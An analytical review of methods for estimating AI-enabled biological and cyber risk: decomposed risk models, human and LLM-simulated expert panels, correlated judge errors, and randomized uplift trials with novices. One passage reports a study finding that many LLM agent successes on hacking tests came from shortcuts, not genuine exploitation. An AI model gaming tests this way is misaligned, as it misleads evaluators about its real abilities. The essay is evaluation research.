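Experts who estimate the risk of an epidemic in one step leave most of their assumptions hidden. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for GovAI, splits the estimate into parts that people can dispute separately. The model covers attacks by individuals or very small groups. It has three types of people: biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, graduates in science and engineering, and everyone else. For each type, the yearly risk is roughly:

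people × share with the laboratory skills × share who could carry out the plan without being stopped × share who would try that year × chance that the attack starts an epidemic

A sixth parameter, the number of deaths in such an epidemic, converts the risk into expected deaths per year.

Righetti then asks what would change if AI passed two tests. In the first, a randomized trial would have to show that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory. In the second, judges would have to score graduates' AI-assisted attack plans at an average of 7 out of 9 on the scale from RAND's 2024 study. If AI passed both tests and nobody added new safeguards, the yearly risk of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

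Righetti's estimates are very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4% without the new AI abilities and 0.15% to 13% with them. Much of the uncertainty is about things that affect both figures in the same way, such as how many people would ever want to cause an epidemic, so the overlap between the ranges doesn't mean that the abilities might reduce the risk.

Most of the sevenfold increase in risk depends on judgments about side effects that the trial wouldn't measure. The trial would show only that the share of graduates with the necessary skills had risen from 1% to 11%. Righetti also assumes that biologists would become twice as likely to succeed and everyone else ten times as likely, and that people other than the biologists would be twice as willing to try. Multiplying the report's central estimates reproduces the sevenfold increase. If only the graduates' skills change, the risk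 roughly triples, which accounts for about a third of the added risk.

Six subject experts and five generalist forecasters reviewed the model. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.1% without the new abilities and 0.6% with them, fairly close to Righetti's. However, they had read a draft with Righetti's estimates and reasoning, which may have pulled their answers toward those numbers. The results also aren't independent of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, because Righetti used data from it and the institute recommended the five forecasters based on their answers to it.

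Individual reviewers disagreed much more than the medians suggest. For some parameters, one reviewer's entire 90% range lay above another's. In the institute's larger survey, respondents split into two groups on whether anyone already knows of a virus design that could credibly start an epidemic. As in SaferAI's pilot, part of the split came from the wording. Some respondents who were almost certain that someone does pointed to past pandemic viruses, although these wouldn't necessarily cause a new pandemic today. Righetti gave the survey little weight on this point and relied largely on private conversations with experts, which outsiders can't check.

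### Combining answers that nobody can check

The studies turned their experts' answers into a single result in different ways:

| Study | Method of combining | What happens to disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's pilot | Average | Appears as a wide confidence interval, with a separate average for each group |
| SaferAI's ransomware panel | Equal mixture of the experts' distributions | Stays in the final distribution |
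| Forecasting Research Institute | Median | Mostly disappears from the headline figure |
| GovAI's review | Median of the low, middle and high estimates | Mostly disappears from the combined range, but individual ranges appear beside it |

The choice of how to combine estimates matters most when experts fall into two camps. In SaferAI's pilot, the five estimates for the hardest task were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%. Their average is 58%, at least 12 points from every expert's estimate. Their median is 70%, which does not reflect the two low estimates. If two more experts had also answered 38%, the median would have dropped to 38%. A mixture would put 40% of the weight on the low estimates and 60% on the high ones.

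Murray and colleagues built the mixture for the ransomware scenario by simulation. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for every part of the attack from that expert's answers, and multiplies the values. Using one expert per run preserves the link between a person's answers. Suppose one expert thinks that AI doubles each of four factors and another thinks it changes none of them. The first expects 16 times the risk and the second expects no change, so the average is 8.5 times. Averaging each factor across the experts first would give 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 5 times.

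A mixture can still produce a misleading average. In the ransomware results, a small share of very high values pulled the average risk with AI above at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

None of the quantities estimated in these studies has a known true value, and most never will. Nobody will observe how often criminals succeed with a model whose hardest solvable task is Frog WAF. We will learn whether a human-caused epidemic happens in 2028, but a year without one is 99.7% likely if the risk is 0.3% and 98.5% likely if it is 1.5%. Even ten such years would be 97% likely in the first case and 86% likely in the second, so they would barely help to decide between the two estimates.

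None of the headline estimates gives more weight to experts with a better record. Parry and colleagues came closest, scoring their 77 participants on 12 questions that the laboratory trial had answered and then analysing the 15 top scorers separately. This is similar to using seed questions, but all 12 came from a single trial, so participants may have scored well simply by expecting novices to struggle. The top 15 gave a median estimate of outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. Selecting the most accurate forecasters reduced the disagreement, but the middle half of their estimates still ran from 0.01% to about 0.7%, a roughly seventyfold range.

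## Panels of language models in place of experts

A scenario like the one in SaferAI's ransomware study can take human experts up to a month of part-time work, according to Murray and colleagues, and few people know both AI and the relevant field. SaferAI and others have therefore tried using language models to simulate the experts.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) use language models instead of experts for almost the whole Delphi method. An ordinary three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, and its experts may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. Using GPT-5.1, Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's pilot in five minutes for $1.69.

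### How the model panel works

Five copies of one model each receive a persona, a short description of the expert to play. The cybersecurity panel has a defensive specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each copy reads the same evidence, gives an estimate and writes down its reasons. Another copy acts as mediator and summarizes the estimates and arguments without naming anyone or recommending a value. The five then revise their estimates, and the panel's answer is the average of the final ones.

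Unlike a panel of people, a panel of models can answer each question with a fresh copy that has no memory of earlier answers, so those answers can't influence the next one. Researchers can also rerun it whenever the evidence changes. Lorenz and Fritz had GPT-5.1 repeat a study of melting ice sheets with newer observations added, and its median estimates of sea-level rise fell by 11% to 28%. This shows that updating the estimates is easy, but it doesn't show that the new ones are better.

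### Predicting a missing score

Nobody knows how many criminal groups AI will attract to ransomware, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the panel's accuracy on a related question with a known answer. They took the published success rates of AI agents on three hacking tests, hid one rate, and asked the panel to estimate it from the others and from short descriptions of the agents. BountyBench, for example, has rates for ten agents on three kinds of task: finding a flaw, exploiting it and patching it. They gave the panel 29 of these 30 rates and asked it to estimate the hidden one.

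GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 both estimated the rates well. The correlation between estimated and actual rates was between 0.91 and 0.98, depending on the model and the test, and the average error was about 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. The ranges around the estimates were much less reliable, containing the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases.

The models made these predictions in a single round without a mediator. The good results are therefore evidence for averaging five answers from one model, but not for the feedback rounds that make the method a Delphi.

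Memory can't explain most of the models' accuracy on Cybench, though some of the results might have been in their training data. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the models for the Cybench rates from memory alone, the average errors were 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 in the main test.

Knowledge of the agents explains much more. In the paper's first version, Lorenz and Fritz removed all names and descriptions, leaving only the numbers. The correlation fell from above 0.85 to around zero or below on Cybench, and from above 0.94 to between 0.5 and 0.7 on CyberGym, the third test. On BountyBench the correlation was still about 0.82, but simply averaging the other agents' rates on the same kind of task gives 0.79. On Cybench, restoring the agents' descriptions helped more than restoring the test's description.

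Lorenz and Fritz reasonably take this as a sign that the panel uses evidence properly, but the evidence was mostly about which AI models are stronger than others. In one case, a persona estimated that GPT-4o would score about 30% because it is weaker than a model that scored 60% and stronger than one that scored 22.5%. Making this kind of estimate does not require being able to solve any of the test questions.

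Judging whether an answer key is right requires solving the questions. An estimate of an overall success rate can be useful even if it is five percentage points off, but the keyed answer to a multiple-choice question is either right or wrong. So the correlations are no evidence that a model panel could check a key, and weak evidence that it could identify which individual items are hard.

### Agreement with human panels

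Lorenz and Fritz also compared the model panels with human ones. In the repeat of SaferAI's pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5.0 points on average, while the two human groups were 16.6 points apart. But Groups A and B disagreed about whether hacking puzzles are informative about real attacks, and GPT-5.1's closeness to Group A doesn't show that Group A is right. SaferAI's own simulated experts, which used a different model, had earlier resembled the more conservative human experts.

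The biggest gap between the models and the humans was on Unbreakable, the middle task of the five. The models gave the criminals a 51% to 61% chance of success, while the human groups gave them 30% to 39%. The human experts had pointed out that this task's first solve time made it look harder than it was. The models may have treated the solve time as an accurate measure of difficulty.

For the ransomware scenario, the model panels were close to the human experts on probabilities but not on quantities. These are the median final estimates for the most capable AI in the study:

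| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives about 12,000 attacks a year for the human experts, 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus 4.1. The written reasons don't explain the difference between the two model panels, because both sets include the same limits, such as law enforcement and a saturated market.

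### The ambiguous ransom question

One disagreement did have a clear cause. The experts' worksheet listed the share of victims who pay (30%) and the average payment among those who do ($550,000), followed by a question about the average ransom. The human experts started from $550,000, as intended. Four of the five personas in each model panel started from 30% of that, or $165,000, which is the average over all successful attacks, including those where the victim pays nothing.

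Feedback made this worse in the Opus 4.1 panel. The only persona with the intended reading had answered $575,000. After the mediator reported that one expert's estimate was notably higher than the rest, the persona cut its answer to $275,000 because its first estimate was an outlier. None of the written reasons mentioned the two possible starting points, so the mediator had no explanation to pass on. In the GPT-5.1 panel, the persona with the intended reading kept its answer and suggested that the others had mixed the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

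When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona's first estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000. Model panels could therefore be a cheap way to find ambiguous questions before human experts see them. But Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning in detail; the final estimates alone would have looked like growing agreement.

### SaferAI's simulated experts

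SaferAI simulated its experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas. It used a single round because a second had not noticeably improved the estimates in early trials. SaferAI's work is not fully independent of Scalable Delphi, since Fritz co-wrote both papers and Scalable Delphi adapted its cybersecurity personas from SaferAI's.

Murray and colleagues compared the simulated experts with the nine human experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated quantity estimates were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%.

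Errors in quantities compound because the risk model multiplies its parts together. If the number of groups and the number of attacks per group are both 70% too low, the total is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of what it should be. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated ones. Murray and colleagues accept that their simulated results may systematically underestimate risk.

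The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues suspect that the personas were too similar, though there could have been good reasons for the agreement.

In some cases, the simulated experts estimated less risk for a harder task than for an easier one. This is inconsistent, because the instructions stated that the AI could solve every task up to and including the one described. The simulated experts may have focused on how relevant each task was to the attack and ignored the easier ones. Murray and colleagues also consider whether the models judged the tasks' difficulty better than SaferAI did when ranking them, or whether the human experts' estimates rose steadily only because they saw all the tasks at once.

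Narrow ranges also help explain why, in two of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was lower with the AI of late 2025 than without any AI. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could slow skilled attackers down, but they also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline. If the baseline's best guess is $10 million but the true figure could plausibly be $100 million, the average is well above $10 million. Replacing that range with $8 million to $12 million lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

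SaferAI compared simulated and human experts on one scenario, then used only simulated experts for the other eight, with one human specialist checking the results for implausible values. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) call this "validate-then-simulate" and classify it as heuristic. They find little consensus on what would show that models are valid stand-ins for people. A good match between simulated and human estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies is weak evidence that the two would match for espionage by a government, for which no human panel gave estimates.

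### Five personas are not five experts

Averaging works best when people make different mistakes. In the ransomware comparison, two personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points in the first round, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the gap between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. In the pilot, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the average estimates by two to three points. The choice of model matters more than the persona, so Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the differences between models, not by the panel's final agreement.

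Using different models helps, but less than it might seem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten models that act as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where n is the number of judges and r is the correlation:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

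Adding more judges hardly helps, because with the same correlation even a thousand would be worth fewer than five independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine models from seven families were worth about two independent votes on questions about how one sentence relates to another.

Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between more accurate models and between models from the same developer. A different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, specialized AI judges at marking answers against criteria, the same method machine graders use for open-answer CBRN items. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialized judge. Some of these errors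 may not be the judges' fault, because the human markers also disagreed on some answers.

Seed questions can identify weak models on a panel. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, used a fifth of the questions in two multiple-choice tests as seed questions to set weights, and scored the panels on the rest. A model's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers, so a model that typically gives them 90% counts twice as much as one that gives them 45%. Zheng and Zhang call the method Cooke-style, but it scores each question separately, and Cooke objects to rules of that kind.

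With three similarly strong models, weighting made little difference. On the easier test, the weighted panel got 94.0% right and a simple majority vote got 94.2%. With seven models of mixed quality, weighting raised accuracy on the harder test from 83.8% to 87.8%, but the best single model scored 88.0%. Weighting also cannot correct a mistake that every model makes.

### When models set the standard for models

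Shared errors are a particular problem when the panel's answers become part of a test for other models. If all the models on a panel have learned the same mistake and put it in the answer key, a tested model must repeat that mistake to get the point. The score then partly measures how similar the tested model is to the panel. Model-run audits of answer keys and the automated ranking of BountyBench tasks carry a similar risk.

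The same problem can affect the checks. Lorenz and Fritz had GPT-5.5 classify the reasons that human experts, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 gave for their estimates. They acknowledge that a model may treat other models from its own family differently, though they expect the effect to be small in their study.

Their broader reply is that nobody can observe the quantities in question, so researchers can only check whether a panel fails tests that any reliable estimator should pass, and that human panels have the same limitation. This is a fair defense of using models for risk estimates that nobody can verify, but it is less convincing for answer keys, since a specialist can often look up or measure the correct answer. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share.

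Murray and colleagues argue that simulated experts would be useful even if they were only as good as human forecasters, because they are much faster and cheaper. But Jackson and colleagues list the calibration of simulated experts against real outcomes as an open problem, partly because the human baselines are uncertain. SaferAI concedes that two methods can agree and both be wrong. It hopes to publish predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps people with hacking tasks, and then compare them with the results.

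## Human trials that test whether scores predict real performance

SaferAI hopes to compare its predictions with trials because a trial, unlike a panel, produces a known answer. Trials also test criterion validity, which is whether scores predict real performance. Better test items can't establish this. A written baking exam could have a flawless answer key and accurate difficulty ratings and still not show who can bake a good loaf. To find that out, an examiner has to watch people bake. For dangerous capability tests, researchers give some people a practical task and a model, give similar people the same task without the model, and compare the results.

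Scores can overstate skill even when software checks the answers. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) traces how six models obtained the secret phrases in several hacking tests. For the median model, only 62% of successes on Cybench were genuine, and the rest came from shortcuts. Across the tests, models got as far as exploiting a flaw in 89% of genuine successes but only 42% of shortcuts. The shortcuts also produced the correct phrase, so the answer key was not at fault.

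### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial whose outcome the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 77 had tried to predict. From June to August 2025, 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices.

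The trial had five tasks: measuring small amounts of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. Participants knew the goal of each task but got no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. Before the trial began, the researchers registered its main outcome as the share of participants who completed all of the middle three tasks. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

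| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | about 0.97 to 1.60 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The main result rests on four successes in one group and five in the other, too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters, or they could have more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

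The secondary results suggest a modest benefit from using models. The difference in growing cells just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), on a one-sided test that did not consider whether models lower performance. The difference was larger among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, where 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, but this comparison leaves out everyone who dropped out. People with models also grew cells successfully about six days sooner.

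Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps the completion rate was higher in the group with models. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results, because anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones. The researchers estimated the effect on a typical task by combining all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. The estimate gives an 86% probability that the models helped, and indicates that an effect much larger than 2.6-fold is unlikely.

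### Similar models on written tests

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without language models on computer-based tasks from eight biology tests. The models, which included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. On VCT, the virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, above the virologists' average of about 22%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

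The abstract describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of roughly 3.5, from about 5% to about 17%. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87. In the laboratory trial, the odds ratio for growing cells was about 1.8, with an interval from roughly 0.9 to 3.5. Because the intervals overlap, the two studies don't prove that models help less in the laboratory, but the results for both the cell task and the core tasks suggest that they do.

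Only ten people answered all the written questions in Zhang and colleagues' study, alternating between tasks with and without models. With so few people, individual habits could greatly influence the result, even if each person answers many questions. Another 47 people, with technical backgrounds, did the coding tasks.

On one long virology task, the benefit disappeared, with participants scoring 53% with models and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper that the task was based on, so they suspect that models normally help partly by finding the right source. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes this result less reliable.

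### Why written tests and bench work differ

Hong and colleagues suggest one reason why tests overestimate how useful models are to beginners. An expert who writes a test question has already noticed what went wrong and described it in technical terms, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to do both before a model can help.

Beginners also struggle to tell good advice from bad. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants with models were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% sure of an answer. A mistake that loses one mark on a test can ruin days of work in a laboratory. During the DNA task, models often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

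Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A video can show skills that are hard to put into words, such as how to recognize healthy cells or hold an instrument, while a chatbot mostly has to describe them.

The novices may also have used the models poorly. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, but novices using models scored 25%. In the laboratory, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model find the problem. More practice might produce a larger benefit, but people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Hong and colleagues can't tell how much of the gap comes from the tests and how much from the users.

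Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, saw another problem while preparing a small trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. An early version of the trial used a model that could see and talk, and it often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. This seemed to stop when the researchers switched to OpenAI's o1, though some participants said its long answers slowed them down.

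The final version had ten participants, all laboratory employees with no experience of this kind of work. They had three days to complete a common procedure with bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If o1 made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favor about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four with o1 and three with only the internet. A chemical test confirmed the product for three people in the o1 group and two in the internet group. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, which could have hidden a real difference between the groups.

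### Predictions made before the result

The laboratory trial is one of the few cases in which researchers could check experts' predictions on this subject. Parry and colleagues asked 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 generalist forecasters what share of each trial group would complete the three core tasks. The table shows their median answers and the rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial.

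| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption in the trial's plan | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Generalist forecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' largest error was overestimating how many people would succeed with the internet alone, without AI. They expected more than four times as many as actually did. They may have been thinking of the beginners they usually meet, who have a supervisor to ask.

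It is less clear who was wrong about the effect of the models. The whole panel's medians imply that models would multiply the success rate by about 2.3, and the virologists' imply 1.3. Both ratios lie within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. But the panel clearly overestimated the absolute effect. It expected models to add 15 percentage points, while the trial's results are compatible with anything from about 10 points fewer to 7 points more.

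The 15 top scorers on Parry and colleagues' 12 questions about the trial were ten generalists and five biosecurity experts. If all three groups were equally good, the chance of having no virologist in the top 15 would be below 2%. This is stronger evidence than the differences between the medians that the virologists were worse at answering these questions, although a single mistake about novices in general could have lowered their scores on many of them.

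Specialists also misjudged difficulty in both directions. Expert advice and pilot runs had suggested that the workflow would be easier for novices than it was. Growing cells should have been hard, because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. The trial supports OpenAI's hypothesis that hands-on skill is an obstacle for the workflow as a whole, but not for every skill in it.

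After learning the result, the forecasters predicted the results of repeating the trial with newer models. Their median prediction for the group with models was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The institute's two panels had erred in opposite directions, so it is hard to guess whether these predictions are too high or too low.

### Trials in cybersecurity

The closest equivalent in cybersecurity is a trial that AISI commissioned from RAND. According to RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 157 people of varying skill, half of them with AI tools, attempted challenges such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026. RAND later reported that the benefit of the AI tools was not statistically significant. It also found that the AI models of April 2026 make offensive hacking much more accessible than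 the 2025 models did, even to people without special expertise.

A benefit can also depend on the user's skill. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a three-day hacking competition with 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that did not. Experienced teams that used agents did considerably better than experienced teams that didn't, but less skilled teams that used them did worse than their peers. The organizer, Hack The Box, didn't assign the agents at random, so the teams that used them may have differed in other ways. If the pattern is real, a trial with only novices would underestimate how much agents help the people best able to carry out an attack.

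None of these studies compares test scores with success in real intrusions. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) explains why the two could differ. In a typical competition task, the target is known, it definitely has a flaw, and nobody is defending it. A real attacker has to find a vulnerable machine among sound ones, move from one machine to the next and avoid detection. The survey also concludes that success on single steps doesn't reliably predict success on a whole attack. According to the survey, current tests probably overestimate what AI can do in practice, partly because models may have memorized published solutions.

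### What makes a stand-in task fair

Researchers can't ask people to carry out a real attack, so every trial uses a safe substitute. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose five criteria for a good one, in order of importance:

- It is safe, even if a participant makes a mistake.
- Very few people can complete it without AI, which leaves room for a benefit to show.
- It represents something that the attacker in question would have to do, with similar equipment.
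- It has separate parts, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next.
- Its results come from measurements and not from an observer's opinion.

Their own task failed the second criterion, since three of the five people without AI completed it. Hong and colleagues' core tasks were instead so hard that hardly anyone finished them with or without a model. A useful task has to be too hard for most people alone but achievable with help, and researchers need good difficulty estimates to find one.

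The third criterion is the hardest to check. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the work, and didn't ask participants to join the steps into one continuous project. Gupta and colleagues' study for Amazon covered more stages of an attack, but only on paper.

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of this kind. One, who was working on a cybersecurity study, worried that its practice environments might not resemble real networks: "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Another pointed out that a study has to pick one route to an attack, and that finding no benefit there doesn't rule out a benefit on other routes. Researchers also can't recruit real attackers, and the students who stand in for them may be less determined.

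One suggestion from the interviews is to ask specialists and decision-makers, before the trial starts, how good a stand-in is, and to record what they would conclude from each possible result. This makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. But whether the stand-in resembles a real attack would still be a matter of expert opinion.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want to replace some of that opinion with measurement. They would describe each task by 18 features, such as its complexity and the expertise it requires, and calculate from these a similarity S between the stand-in and the real task. They would then measure how much AI helps on many pairs of tasks and check whether the benefit on one predicts the benefit on the other. From these results, they would estimate the probability that a stand-in with a given similarity is valid:

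P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β₀ − β₁S))

The real task is too dangerous to include, so the pairs would have to be safe tasks, and researchers would have to assume the same relationship holds for dangerous ones. Nobody has yet fitted the formula to data. In their worked example, Vaccaro and colleagues choose β₀ = 0.75 and β₁ = 1.59, which gives a stand-in with a similarity of 0.78 an 88% chance of being valid. With the same values, a task with a similarity of 0 would have a 68% chance, so the example shouldn't reassure anyone about a particular stand-in.

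The paper also gives two different standards for a "valid" stand-in. One part requires the stand-in to explain at least 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks, while another requires only a correlation of 0.25 between the benefits on the two tasks, which would explain about 6% of the variation.

### Trials that outlast their models

The models in a trial are usually out of date by the time the results appear. METR (2026), which employs one of the laboratory trial's senior authors, counts four new leading models released during the eight-week trial. Participants got GPT-5 for about the last two weeks and Opus 4.1 for the last week, so the result doesn't describe any single model. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and models have improved a great deal since.

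Users' skill with AI can also change. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected complete beginners to benefit little at first, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning to use AI. A trial measures how well people use a model now, but a developer deciding whether to release it also needs to know how well they will use it in a few years.

METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the cheaper tests that developers run on each new model. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since four people worked on the trial for more than a year. It also warns that trials with expert teams would be much harder to design. The three biology trials all used novices, so they provide little evidence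 about OpenAI's Critical level or Anthropic's CB-2, which concern whether a model could assist or replace specialists.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using trials of older models to fit a formula that estimates how much a new model helps people, based on its scores on several tests. A new human trial would be needed only as a spot check or when the estimate passes a threshold. The formula would measure criterion validity directly, because a test that didn't predict human performance would get a weight close to zero. Fitting it would require results for many models on the same practical task, but the Los Alamos trial used one model, and the larger laboratory trial let people switch freely between several.
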